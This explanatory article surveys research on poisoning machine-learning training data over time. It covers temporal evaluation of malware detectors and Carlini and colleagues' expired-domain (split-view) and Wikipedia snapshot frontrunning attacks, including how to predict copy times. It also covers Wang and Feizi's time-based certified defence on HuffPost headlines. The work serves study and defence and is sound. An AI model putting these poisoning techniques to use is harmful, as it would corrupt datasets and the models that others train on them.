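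The test used a network that had already reached about 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacker could see the model and make faint changes to incoming images. Without preparation, one poisoned batch reduced accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points. The drop was 3 to 12 points when the attacker first altered every image during a preparation phase, and 2 to 6 points when the attacker altered only a tenth of them.

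After the model had been prepared, even a later batch of clean images reduced its accuracy by 4 to 8 points, although the same batch slightly improved the unprepared model. An operator who checked the newest data for the cause would find nothing wrong with it.

Pang and colleagues also report a far larger drop in accuracy, from 82% to 28% in one update, in a simulation of federated learning. In federated learning, people train a shared model on their own devices and send back changes to its parameters. The attacker altered those changes directly, which makes the attack model poisoning. Limiting the size of each change helped, and the strictest limit kept accuracy above 76%, but such limits also slow normal learning.

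With monthly releases, the attack should matter most when the operator keeps adjusting the existing model, because the preparation is stored in the model's parameters. An operator who trains from scratch discards those parameters and normally shuffles the data, which destroys the order the attack relies on. A check before release would also catch a sudden collapse, but the operator would still have only an old model and a misleading clue about what went wrong.

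All these streams were artificial. The researchers fed the model existing datasets or generated numbers, one piece at a time. Each example had a position in the stream but no date, and the unpoisoned data did not change as it does in real life.

### Testing only on the future

Researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test sets. If the data covers several years, the model can then be trained on examples newer than those it is tested on. For example, if a new phone goes on sale in June, a random split puts some headlines about it in the training set and others in the test set, so the classifier recognises the phone's name and does well. A model released in May would not have had that name in its training data.

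*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters for Android malware detectors. Malware comes in families of close variants. A random split probably puts some member of every family in the training set, including families that appeared after most of the training apps came out. The study re-tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

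With random splits, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, DREBIN's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for testing malware detectors. First, the training data must predate the test data. Second, the malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. If all the malware is older, a detector can score well by recognising old apps, for example by their lack of newer Android features. Third, the test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which they estimate at about 10% for Android.

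A higher share of malware in the test data can raise F1 without any change to the detector. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, a detector that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps catches 80 and raises 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, the same detector catches 720 and raises 5 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89. MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even in date order when malware made up 90% of both the training and the test data.

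To compare detectors over a long period, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a measure called area under time (AUT). The tester calculates a score such as F1 for each of *N* months, giving *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, where *n* = *N*. AUT is the area under the line joining those scores, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1:

AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃)/2 + … + (*f*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ)/2] / (*N* − 1).

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a third detector, based on deep learning, 0.64. DREBIN did better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months, so it would have ranked first in a shorter test.

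AUT is a sensible summary of gradual decline, but AUT alone would be a poor summary of poisoning. A detector that scores 0.9 in every month except one in the middle, when an attack lowers its score to 0.1, still has an AUT of 0.87. The monthly scores need to be published alongside it.

Tests in date order can still use information that wasn't available at the time. Pendlebury and colleagues labelled apps using antivirus reports, and their data stopped at 2016 partly because such reports take about a year to settle. Someone retraining a detector in January 2015 would not yet have had settled labels for apps from the month before. In their main tests, Pendlebury and colleagues also trained each detector only once and measured how its performance changed over time. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that performance may still be inconsistent over time when the operator retrains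 the detector.

### How much a model declines without an attacker

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to five dated collections: yearbook photos, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and research paper titles. For each one, they trained a model on earlier data and compared its performance on held-out examples from the same years with its performance on examples from later years.

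A classifier trained on HuffPost headlines up to 2015 put 79.4% of headlines from that period in the right category, but only 70.4% of later ones. Accuracy on yearbook photos fell from 98% to 79.5%, and to 63% in the worst later period. Accuracy on satellite images fell by only four points. Yao and colleagues tried 13 training methods, including several designed for changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. On later headlines, every method scored between 69% and 71%.

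Nobody had attacked these models. If a tester poisons a headline classifier and its accuracy falls by nine points over the next few years, the poison may have had no effect. To find out, the tester has to run the same series of updates on the same data without the poison and compare the two models at every release. A random split also makes this comparison impossible, because it would put headlines planted in June into the training data of a model tested on headlines from May.

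Yao and colleagues train one model in their main test and don't update it. In a second version, the tester updates the model at each time step, scores it on the next few, and reports both the average and the worst result. This is close to a series of releases. To turn it into a poisoning test, someone would still have to decide when the attacker can add data, how much, and what the attacker can see between updates.

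## 2023: how attackers can time web data collection

Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker can put examples into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) presents two cheap ways for an outsider to do this when the data comes from the open web. Both depend on timing. The attacker can change what is at a web address after the dataset's makers have collected the address, or change a page just before someone copies it.

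### Buying an address that is already in the dataset

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, rather than the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion addresses. Anyone who wants to train a model on such a dataset downloads the images from those addresses.

Some people download the images years after the dataset's makers compiled the list of image addresses. By then some domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and put new images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the makers and the later downloaders see different content at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions or add addresses to the list, but doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase includes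 the new images.

To measure how much of this content was for sale, the researchers used two data centres to look up the domains in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar also offered it for sale. At 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. The table gives results for six of the datasets, including how much of each an attacker could control for $1,000.

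| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads a month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
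| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out while the study was under way, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting image URLs, and some of the domains expired before they finished.

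Even shares this small can do damage. The researchers tested this by training a model to match images with text, using their own copy of LAION-400M. To make the model label an unrelated photo as "apple", they found 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains that were cheap to buy, then replaced them all with the photo. Those images made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and the method worked for 60% of the ten labels they tried. A similar attack made an image filter flag 90% of the targeted harmless pictures as unsafe.

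### Who still downloads old datasets, and has anyone done this?

The attack affects only people who download a dataset after the attacker has bought the domains. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset: the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. They logged requests for a year from August 2022 and returned an error message instead of an image so that nobody's dataset changed.

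The six domains for a given dataset had nothing else in common, so a computer that requested images from all of them was probably downloading that dataset. The researchers counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of that address's requests to their domains also had to be for that dataset. For CC-3M, these criteria reduced the count from 2,401 IP addresses a month to 64. They miss downloads split across several IP addresses, so the true number is probably higher. Even so, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

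The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, by searching for domains where both the images and the owner had changed since the dataset's release. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. Its new owner was a domain speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found no attack in LAION-400M, but this is weaker evidence because they checked only a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes. About 183 million of the dataset's images had changed, too many to investigate.

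The reviewers who accepted the study for a security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked those checks. Their reply is a good reason to worry about the attack, although the reviewers were right that the basic remedy was already well known.

### An edit timed for the snapshot

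An attacker can poison Wikipedia training data by timing a malicious edit to be on the page when a snapshot is taken, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so people who want its text for training use snapshots published by its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation. Volunteers often undo bad edits within minutes, but an edit that has already been copied stays in that snapshot permanently.

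In 2022 Wikimedia made snapshots of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked at once, each copying its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers, and the whole process took nearly a day. An attacker therefore had to predict when the process would reach a particular page. Wikimedia published the starting time, and the programs worked at a similar speed each time, so the prediction was simple:

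predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the last snapshot reached the page − start of the last snapshot).

If the last snapshot started at midnight and reached a page at 09:40, and this one starts at 02:00, the attacker should expect it to reach the page at about 11:40.

Wikimedia didn't publish the time at which it copied each page, but the researchers could work it out from the public list of edits. Wikimedia must have copied a page after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that doesn't. For a rarely edited page, those two edits may be days apart. But Wikimedia copied pages in order, so edits to neighbouring pages narrow the range. On average, the reconstructed time was at most 27 minutes from the true one. Predicting copy times for the next snapshot added up to about 30 minutes of error in most cases, so an attacker could usually predict a page's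 copy time to within an hour.

The researchers then estimated how long a bad edit stays up. To avoid vandalising Wikipedia, they examined 18 months of existing edits, identified reversions from the wording of editors' comments, and measured the time between each reversion and the edit before it. About half of the reversions came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour.

An attacker has to edit a page before the snapshot copies it, but late enough that volunteers have little time to notice. The researchers calculated that, with the best timing, one attempt per page would succeed on 6.5% of the English Wikipedia's pages. For 35 other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable.

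Nobody could really poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because Wikimedia would block an account or internet address that made so many bad edits. But the estimate is probably too low for an attacker interested in a few pages. It allows only one attempt per page, and it assumes the worse time for the attacker when the snapshot time is uncertain. It is also based on edits that somebody noticed and reverted, and a subtle false statement might stay up much longer than ordinary vandalism.

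### Checking content and delaying snapshots

The proposed defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's exact contents. The dataset's makers publish a hash for each image, and the downloader discards any image whose hash doesn't match. With SHA-256, the type of hash the researchers recommend, an attacker can't feasibly produce a different image that matches.

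Checking hashes can also reject harmless images, because a hash changes when a website resizes or recompresses an image. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the 2018 originals. Strict checking would have rejected the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A "perceptual" hash tolerates small changes, but attackers can design images to fool it.

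For Wikipedia, the researchers suggest copying pages in random order over a longer period. If volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit and the copying takes 24 hours, this would protect about 90% of pages, unless the attacker keeps restoring the edit from new accounts. They also suggest holding each snapshot for a day and applying any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Extending the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of these edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change would help much with pages that few people read or edits that look correct to a human.

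### What has changed since

Six of the datasets in the study now come with SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added hash checking to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But checking is optional, and three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes.

LAION (2024), the non-profit that makes the LAION datasets, reports that it computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 because of the study. The addresses in that dataset came from web crawls up to September 2022. Unless LAION worked from copies saved at the time, an attacker who bought a domain between the crawl and the hashing could have had a poisoned image's hash recorded as that of the original.

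Wikimedia acknowledged the frontrunning problem before the study came out. In January 2026 it decided to stop making the second snapshot each month, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a record on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. An attacker now has 12 chances a year instead of 24, but a poisoned snapshot stays the newest for longer.

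At the same time, Wikimedia released a new set of exports, which it recommended for their stability rather than for any resistance to poisoning. They come from a central table. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* says this table holds the current version of every page and is updated daily. If each export uses one fixed version of the table, an attacker has to predict only the time of the table's last update, instead of a separate time for each page. That could make frontrunning easier, but the 6.5% estimate describes the 2022 system and can't be used to tell whether it does. The older system still produces the widely used file of current articles, and in January 2026 Wikimedia had no plans to remove it.

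The new exports include SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. These are hashes of the finished files, so they let a user confirm that a download matches what Wikimedia published, but they don't reveal a malicious edit that was already in the snapshot.

### Dates and durations in a poisoning test

Split-view poisoning is a problem for any test or defence that relies on the dates of examples. Suppose a news publisher first lists a web address in its dataset in March 2021. In June 2023 an attacker buys the domain and puts a different headline there, and the publisher then downloads the dataset again. If the publisher dates each headline by when it first listed the address, the planted headline appears to be more than two years old. A defence that assumes the attack started recently would trust it. If a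 defence takes a vote among models trained on different months, an attacker with enough old domains could also plant headlines in many past months at once. Wang and Feizi's benchmark assumes that attackers can't forge these dates, so an operator who relies on its results has to prevent such forgery.

A collector can store a hash of each item with the date it first saw that exact content. If the hash has changed at the next download, the collector treats the item as new and gives it that day's date; otherwise, the item keeps its original date. The date printed on a web page is unreliable because the page's owner can change it. Under this policy, the 1.8 million altered CC-3M images would stay in the dataset with later dates instead of being discarded, although older periods would have less data. An operator that keeps a copy of everything it collects avoids the problem of content changing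 between downloads, because it never has to return to the original address.

In frontrunning, the attacker makes the edit shortly before the snapshot, and the edit's date is accurate. The whole attack may last only minutes, but the edit can stay in the training data for years if the operator keeps every old snapshot. A test should therefore report how long the attacker was active separately from how many releases were trained on the poisoned data. An attacker who repeats the edit before every snapshot is running a long attack, even if each edit is visible for only a few minutes.

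Test results also depend on when the poisoned examples are planted. An edit that stays up for five minutes at a random point in a 30-day month has about one chance in 8,640 of being on the page when a monthly snapshot copies it. A tester who simulates moderation but plants the poison at random times would conclude that moderation stops nearly everything. A fairer test gives the attacker the collection schedule and must also simulate any randomisation or delay the operator adds to it.

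## 2023: a benchmark built on 71 months of news headlines

Wang and Feizi presented their benchmark at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. It includes a way to describe attacks by their dates and a test that uses almost six years of HuffPost headlines to simulate a publisher releasing a new model every month.

### Measuring an attack by its dates

Every example has a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. The benchmark counts in months, so a headline that HuffPost published in month 33 has a birth date of 33. An attack consists of all the examples that the attacker adds, alters or removes before collection ends. Let *T* be the last month of collection, *a* the earliest birth date among those examples and *b* the latest. Then

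earliness = *T* − *a* + 1

duration = *b* − *a* + 1.

Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted. If collection ends in month 40 and the attacker plants headlines in months 33 to 35, the earliness is 40 − 33 + 1 = 8 and the duration is 35 − 33 + 1 = 3. The table compares this attack with three others, all with collection ending in month 40.

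| Months with planted headlines | Number planted | Earliness | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 34 and 35 | 30 | 8 | 3 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 33 and 40 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 36 | 1 |

Neither measure depends on the number of headlines. Months in which the attacker does nothing still count if they fall between the first planted headline and the last. Duration is counted in calendar months, so an attack on 31 January and 1 February has a duration of 2.

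An attack's earliness keeps growing after the attacker stops. Once the publisher has collected data for month 41, the attack in months 33 to 35 has an earliness of 9, while its duration is still 3. A defence that withstands any attack with an earliness of up to 8 is therefore sure to protect the release trained on data up to month 40, but may fail to protect the next release from the same planted headlines. A defence that withstands any attack with a duration of up to 3 protects both releases.

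### How a defence can survive unlimited poison

Suppose the attacker can post any number of headlines, but the earliness is at most 8. If collection ends in month 40, all headlines from before month 33 are clean. As a crude defence, the publisher could train only on those headlines. No attack within the limit could affect that model, even one that replaced every headline from the last eight months. However, the model would have no training data from those months, so it would probably do worse on current headlines.

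A limit on duration is harder to use because the publisher doesn't know which three months to leave out. But all the other months are clean, and models trained on them can outvote the rest. Wang and Feizi use this idea in their defence, temporal aggregation.

Both limits are useful only if time constrains the attacker, which it often does. An attacker can buy more accounts and more posts, but can't normally buy a post from last year. A company that wants a news classifier to misfile a story about its product recall can't start before it knows about the recall. A long attack also gives moderators more chances to notice the planted headlines and ban the accounts.

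Waiting is much easier for an attacker who has no deadline. To get an earliness of 24 months, they can plant some headlines, stop, and wait two years. Governments may be willing to carry on for much longer. The Israeli security think tank INSS (2026) includes the Pravda network among its case studies as "State-Level AI and Wikipedia Poisoning" and dates it from 2014 to 2025, which is longer than the 71 months the benchmark covers.

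An attacker might also buy old accounts. A new headline posted from a five-year-old account still has a new date, so the buyer gains only whatever extra trust the site gives to established users. But if the site lets users edit their old posts, and the operator keeps the original dates, the buyer can add poisoned text that carries an old date. Expired web domains create the same problem.

Wang and Feizi exclude such cases by assuming that attackers can't set birth dates directly, but they allow an attacker to delay honest data. If an attacker blocks an upload in month 33 and restores it in month 36, the attack removes an example from one month and adds one to another, so its duration is 4.

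For many operators, neither a time limit nor a limit on the number of examples will be realistic on its own. Wang and Feizi suggest combining the two. For example, an operator might assume that an attacker could flood the site for two months before anyone reacted, but could supply no more than 1% of the headlines over a longer period.

### The HuffPost archive

The headlines come from the public *News Category Dataset* (Misra, 2022), which contains 210,294 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2022, each with its publication date and one of 42 categories. HuffPost stopped maintaining an extensive archive in 2018, and only about 10,000 of the headlines are from after May of that year. Misra therefore recommends using 2012 to 2017 for research on change over time. Wang and Feizi use February 2012 to December 2017, which gives 191,939 headlines in 41 categories, or about 2,700 a month.

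According to Misra, much of the coverage in 2013 was about wellness, parenting and beauty, and by 2017 the focus had moved to politics, world news and entertainment. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026), which uses the same archive, calls it "highly unbalanced over time", especially for politics during the 2016 presidential campaign. This makes the archive a good test for a defence that has to distinguish poison from distribution shift, or at least work when both are present.

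HuffPost was also a plausible target because outsiders could write for it. Its network of unpaid contributors had more than 100,000 writers when HuffPost closed it in January 2018, according to *HuffPost Kills Its Unpaid Contributor Network* (Price, 2018). In June 2015 the site was planning to recruit 900,000 more and let people publish "with little or no editing", according to *Arianna Huffington’s new platform strategy has one big problem* (Ingram, 2015). People close to the company told Ingram that the figure of 100,000 might include anyone who had ever written for the site, so it is hard to say how much of the archive came from outsiders in a typical month.

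The assumption about dates is shaky when somebody scrapes an archive years after publication, as Misra did. When HuffPost closed its contributor network, it told writers they could still unpublish their old posts, according to an email quoted by Search Engine Journal. Misra first released the dataset four months after the closure. A contributor with posts from 2013 to 2017 could have deleted them all in one afternoon, and anyone who scraped the site afterwards would have missed them. Under the formula, this would count as an attack lasting several years. There is no sign that anyone did this to harm a classifier, but an operator who builds a training set from old web pages can't assume that an attack with a long calculated duration took a long time to carry out.

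Some of the categories also overlap. Arts, Arts & Culture, and Culture & Arts are separate categories, and confusing them lowers a model's score as much as filing a story about Congress under Travel. An attack that moves a headline from one arts category to another therefore counts as a success, even though few publishers would care about the change.

Some sections also appear or disappear over the years, although some of these gaps may be due to the thin archive after 2018. Yao and colleagues, who tested on HuffPost headlines without an attacker, kept only the 11 categories that appear in every year up to 2022. Keeping 41 categories is more realistic, since publishers open new sections. But a classifier trained only on earlier headlines can't recognise a section that didn't exist yet, so every defence will get some headlines wrong.

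The dataset also leaks a little information from the future. Misra removed categories with fewer than 1,000 articles in the whole collection, and an operator in 2015 would not have known which categories those would be.

### One month at a time

The months are numbered from 0, so February 2012 is month 0 and December 2017 is month 70. The test works like this:

1. Train a model on months 0 to 35, which contain about 100,600 headlines.
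2. Test it on the headlines of month 36, February 2015.
3. Add month 36 to the available training data, train a new model and test it on month 37.
4. Continue until a model trained on data up to month 69 has been tested on month 70.

This produces 35 releases and 91,329 test headlines. Because the releases start at month 36, even the first has three years of headlines to draw on. The late start also allows long attacks, since an attack on a model with only 12 months of data can't have an earliness of 24.

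At each step, the tester chooses a limit, such as an earliness of at most 8, and asks which of the new month's headlines the model would classify correctly whatever the attacker did within that limit. The score for the whole test is the robust fraction:

robust fraction = (*R*₃₆ + *R*₃₇ + … + *R*₇₀) / (*N*₃₆ + *N*₃₇ + … + *N*₇₀).

*N*ᵢ is the number of headlines in month *i*, and the denominator, their sum, is 91,329. *R*ᵢ is the number of headlines in month *i* that the release for that month classifies correctly under every attack within the limit. With an earliness limit of 8, for example, an attacker targeting the release for month 41 can add, alter or remove any headlines in months 33 to 40. *R*₄₁ includes a test headline only if every model that could be trained on the resulting data classifies it correctly.

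Months with more headlines have more influence on the result. If 1,800 of 3,000 headlines pass in one month and 800 of 2,000 pass in the next, the robust fraction for the two months is 2,600/5,000, or 52%. The simple average of the two monthly rates would be 50%.

As in Levine and Feizi's tests, the attacker can use a different attack against each headline. The model's accuracy under any single attack within the limit is therefore at least the robust fraction, and may be much higher.

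A headline can also fail the test because the model would have misclassified it even without an attack, so the robust fraction is hard to interpret without the model's ordinary accuracy. A robust fraction of 50% would be impressive for a model that gets 52% of headlines right without an attack, but for one that gets 80% right, it would mean that an attacker might be able to change many correct answers.

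The attacker changes only the training data, and the test headlines stay as HuffPost published them. None contains a planted trigger, so the score does not directly measure resistance to backdoors. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that voting defences also protect against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model with clean training data. But adding an odd phrase to a headline may make the vote closer. To find out how many predictions would still be safe, a tester would have to add the phrase to the test headlines and recalculate the score.

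### Scoring a defence that has no proof

The robust fraction usually can't be measured exactly, because nobody can try every attack. If a defence comes with a certificate, the tester can calculate the fraction of headlines for which the proof works and the answer is correct. The true robust fraction is at least this high, and may be higher because a prediction can be safe even when the proof is too weak to show it.

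A defence such as RONI or ANTIDOTE has no such proof, so the tester can only run some attacks and count the headlines that stay correct under all of them. The true robust fraction can't be higher than that count suggests, but it could be much lower. Suppose a filter keeps 65% of headlines correct under the strongest attacks anyone has tried, and a voting defence has proofs for 45%. The filter's true robust fraction might be 60% or 5%, so the publisher can't tell from these two figures which defence is better.

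This is a serious limitation, because most defences that operators could install today are unproven. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) write in *FullCert* that defences against poisoning still largely rely on heuristics, so adaptive attacks can get around them. That is a good reason to want proofs, but a publisher choosing between two filters would still have to decide which attacks to run and when to start them, and the benchmark doesn't include any attacks.

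Wang and Feizi did not run an attack, and their own defence did not need one because it comes with a proof. The benchmark therefore does not show how much damage a realistic attack would do, or how the damage depends on timing. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested the effect of timing by flipping labels at different stages of training. Flipping them in the middle had little effect on most models, while flipping them near the end or throughout did more harm.

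Those models learned continuously from many devices, so the result may not carry over to a publisher who retrains from scratch. Still, it shows that an attack with low earliness, meaning one that started recently, isn't necessarily weak. The attack near the end had the lowest earliness of the three but did more damage than the one in the middle.

### If the archive is already poisoned

Wang and Feizi treat the HuffPost archive as clean and test what an attacker could have done to it. A real operator can't be sure that the data is clean, but they argue that their proofs still hold. Each proof shows that two training sets lead to the same prediction if they differ only within the time limit, regardless of which one is poisoned. So if the operator's data includes an attack within the limit, a certified prediction is still the one that a clean version of the data would have produced.

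I think of this as the difference between protecting a prediction and scoring it.

The benchmark counts a prediction as correct when it matches HuffPost's label, so the score could be wrong if an attacker chose that label, even though the proof is sound. The guarantee also does not hold if poisoning already in the data began earlier or lasted longer than the limit allows.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. They describe Wang and Feizi's setting as the closest to their own, but point out that its attacker poisons the data "in one shot" and never reacts to the model. This matters less when an operator has a proof and retrains from scratch, because the proof already covers any headlines an adaptive attacker posts within the time limit.

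The objection is stronger when a release affects the honest data that comes after it. In the boiling frog experiments, each week's monitor determined which traffic was used to train the next one. If a poisoned news classifier did the same with headlines, an attack in March could change which honest headlines entered the training data in June, long after the attacker had stopped. If the formula counted only what the attacker posted, it would give that attack a duration of one month. The objection also matters to anyone who tests a defence by attacking it, because an attacker who watches each release may do better than one who follows a fixed schedule.

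### One score for 35 releases

The robust fraction can hide a temporary collapse, as can area under time, the summary score from the Android malware tests. If every month had the same number of headlines, a defence that protected 60% of them each month would score 60%, and so would one that protected all of them for 21 months and none for the next 14.

Publishing *R*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ for each month would fix part of this without extra experiments. Monthly figures would still not show how one attack affects successive releases, because the test considers the worst attack on each headline separately every month. The attack that changes a prediction in month 41 may be unrelated to the one that changes a prediction in month 42. To learn how many releases a single attack in months 33 to 35 would spoil, a tester has to choose one set of planted headlines and keep it in the data while the operator retrains.

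The benchmark also covers only one publisher and one task, and that task is easy to run every month. A headline has its category as soon as HuffPost publishes it, whereas the antivirus labels in the Android malware tests took about a year to settle. Each headline also has a single right answer, while someone testing a chatbot that writes whole paragraphs would first have to decide what counts as a correct response.

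Few researchers seem to have used the benchmark. Lorenz and colleagues cite it only as an example of a threat model with "temporal aspects", and Bose and colleagues discuss its attacker but don't use its test. Even Wang and Feizi, in their follow-up of June 2023, mention the time-based defence in only one sentence and run their experiments on 1.28 million ImageNet photos. Anyone who tests a new defence on the HuffPost headlines will have little to compare it with besides the original results.

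## 2023: voting across time periods and its measured robustness

Those original results are for temporal aggregation, the defence that Wang and Feizi tested on their own benchmark. Like Deep Partition Aggregation, it takes a vote among models, but it groups the training data by date.

Each month's model learns from the latest *n* months of headlines, and the latest *k* models vote. With *n* = 1 and *k* = 24, each model learns from a single month and the vote covers two years. With *n* = 3, March's model learns from January, February and March, and April's learns from February, March and April, so each month's headlines go into three models.

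The operator trains only one model a month. Deep Partition Aggregation would need more training on a growing archive, because its hash function spreads each month's headlines across all the groups, so every model needs retraining. With *n* = 1 and *k* = 24, 58 models are enough for all 35 releases in the benchmark.

### When the vote is certain to survive

The proof relies on the fact that a model votes exactly as it would have without the attack if none of its training months contains poison. It assumes that, in the worst case, the attacker chooses the vote of every other model. The operator then only has to work out which models the attacker can poison.

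If the attack has an earliness of at most *e*, all the poison is in the last *e* months of data. Models trained before then can't have learned from any of it, so the attack can affect only the newest *e* models, however many months each model is trained on.

If the attack has a duration of at most *d*, the poison may be in any *d* consecutive months. With *n* = 1, it can affect *d* consecutive models. With a larger *n*, headlines from the last poisoned month also go into the next *n* − 1 models, so the attack can affect *d* + *n* − 1 consecutive models. The operator doesn't know which models are affected and has to check every possible run of that length.

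Say section A wins the vote and section B is a rival. Let *m* be the number of models the attacker can reach, and let *t* be 1 if B would win a tie and 0 if it would not. The best the attacker can do for B is to make all *m* models vote for it. A still wins if, among the models out of reach,

(votes for A) − (votes for B) ≥ *m* + *t*.

A prediction has a certificate for earliness *e* if this holds for every rival when *m* = *e* and the attacker reaches the newest *e* models. It has a certificate for duration *d* if this holds for every rival and every run of *m* = *d* + *n* − 1 neighbouring models.

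### A vote among nine models

Suppose *n* = 1 and *k* = 9, and the models vote as follows, from oldest to newest:

A A B A A A B A A

A wins 7 to 2, and ties go to A. The table shows the worst an attacker could do within four limits.

| Limit | Models the attacker reaches | Votes out of reach, A to B | Worst result, A to B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliness 3 | Newest three | 5 to 1 | 5 to 4 | A |
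| Earliness 4 | Newest four | 4 to 1 | 4 to 5 | B |
| Duration 2 | Fourth and fifth | 5 to 2 | 5 to 4 | A |
| Duration 3 | Fourth, fifth and sixth | 4 to 2 | 4 to 5 | B |

No other adjacent pair would do more damage than the fourth and fifth, so the certificate covers an earliness of 3 and a duration of 2.

Suppose the votes are the same but *n* = 3. The earliness certificate is still 3, but a single poisoned month can now affect up to three neighbouring models. If those are the fourth, fifth and sixth, B wins by 5 to 4. The vote therefore has no duration certificate, even for a one-month attack.

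The vote can withstand three months of recent poison but not one month of older poison, because the recent poison hasn't yet reached all the models that will train on it. Headlines planted in the latest month have reached only one model so far, and they will go into the next two as well.

The order of the votes also affects the earliness certificate. It would rise to 4 if the two votes for B came from the newest models and fall to 2 if they came from the oldest. The proof already assumes that the newest models are compromised, so the certificate depends on how well the older ones agree.

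### Why 24 models protect against at most 12 months

The certificate is limited even when all *k* models vote for A. If the attacker reaches *m* of them and switches their votes to B, A keeps *k* − *m* votes and can't win once *m* is more than half of *k*. With 24 models and *n* = 1, the certificate therefore cannot exceed 12 months for either earliness or duration, or 11 if B would win a tie.

The upper limit on duration is *k*/2 − *n* + 1, so it falls as *n* grows, while the upper limit on earliness stays the same. With 24 models, the limit on duration is 10 months for *n* = 3, 7 months for *n* = 6, and 1 month for *n* = 12.

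To protect against a two-year attack, an operator would need 48 monthly models, the oldest trained on headlines from four years ago. If the operator used only 24, an attacker who poisoned the data for 13 months could control a majority. If planting 1% of HuffPost's headlines each month were enough to change that month's model, the 13-month attack would take about 350 headlines in total.

### Results on the HuffPost headlines

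All the models in Wang and Feizi's experiment use the same language model, RoBERTa, to turn each headline into a list of numbers called features. Wang and Feizi left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of it for each model. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each section. The experiment covered 20 combinations of *n* and *k*.

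On clean data, their baseline classified 54.09% of the test headlines correctly. The large number of overlapping sections, 41 in all, partly explains the low accuracy. Yao and colleagues' classifier got 70.4% of later headlines right, but with only 11 sections.

Wang and Feizi report that, for *n* = 1 and *k* = 24, the vote withstands poisoning with an earliness of about 8 to 11 months, or a duration of about 6 to 9 months, for a sizable share of the headlines. Even a defence that protected every headline the baseline gets right, and no others, would still leave nearly half unprotected.

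The duration figures are lower, as expected. An attack that began within the last eight months can't have lasted longer than that. Any vote that survives every eight-month attack therefore also survives every attack with an earliness of 8, but the reverse isn't true.

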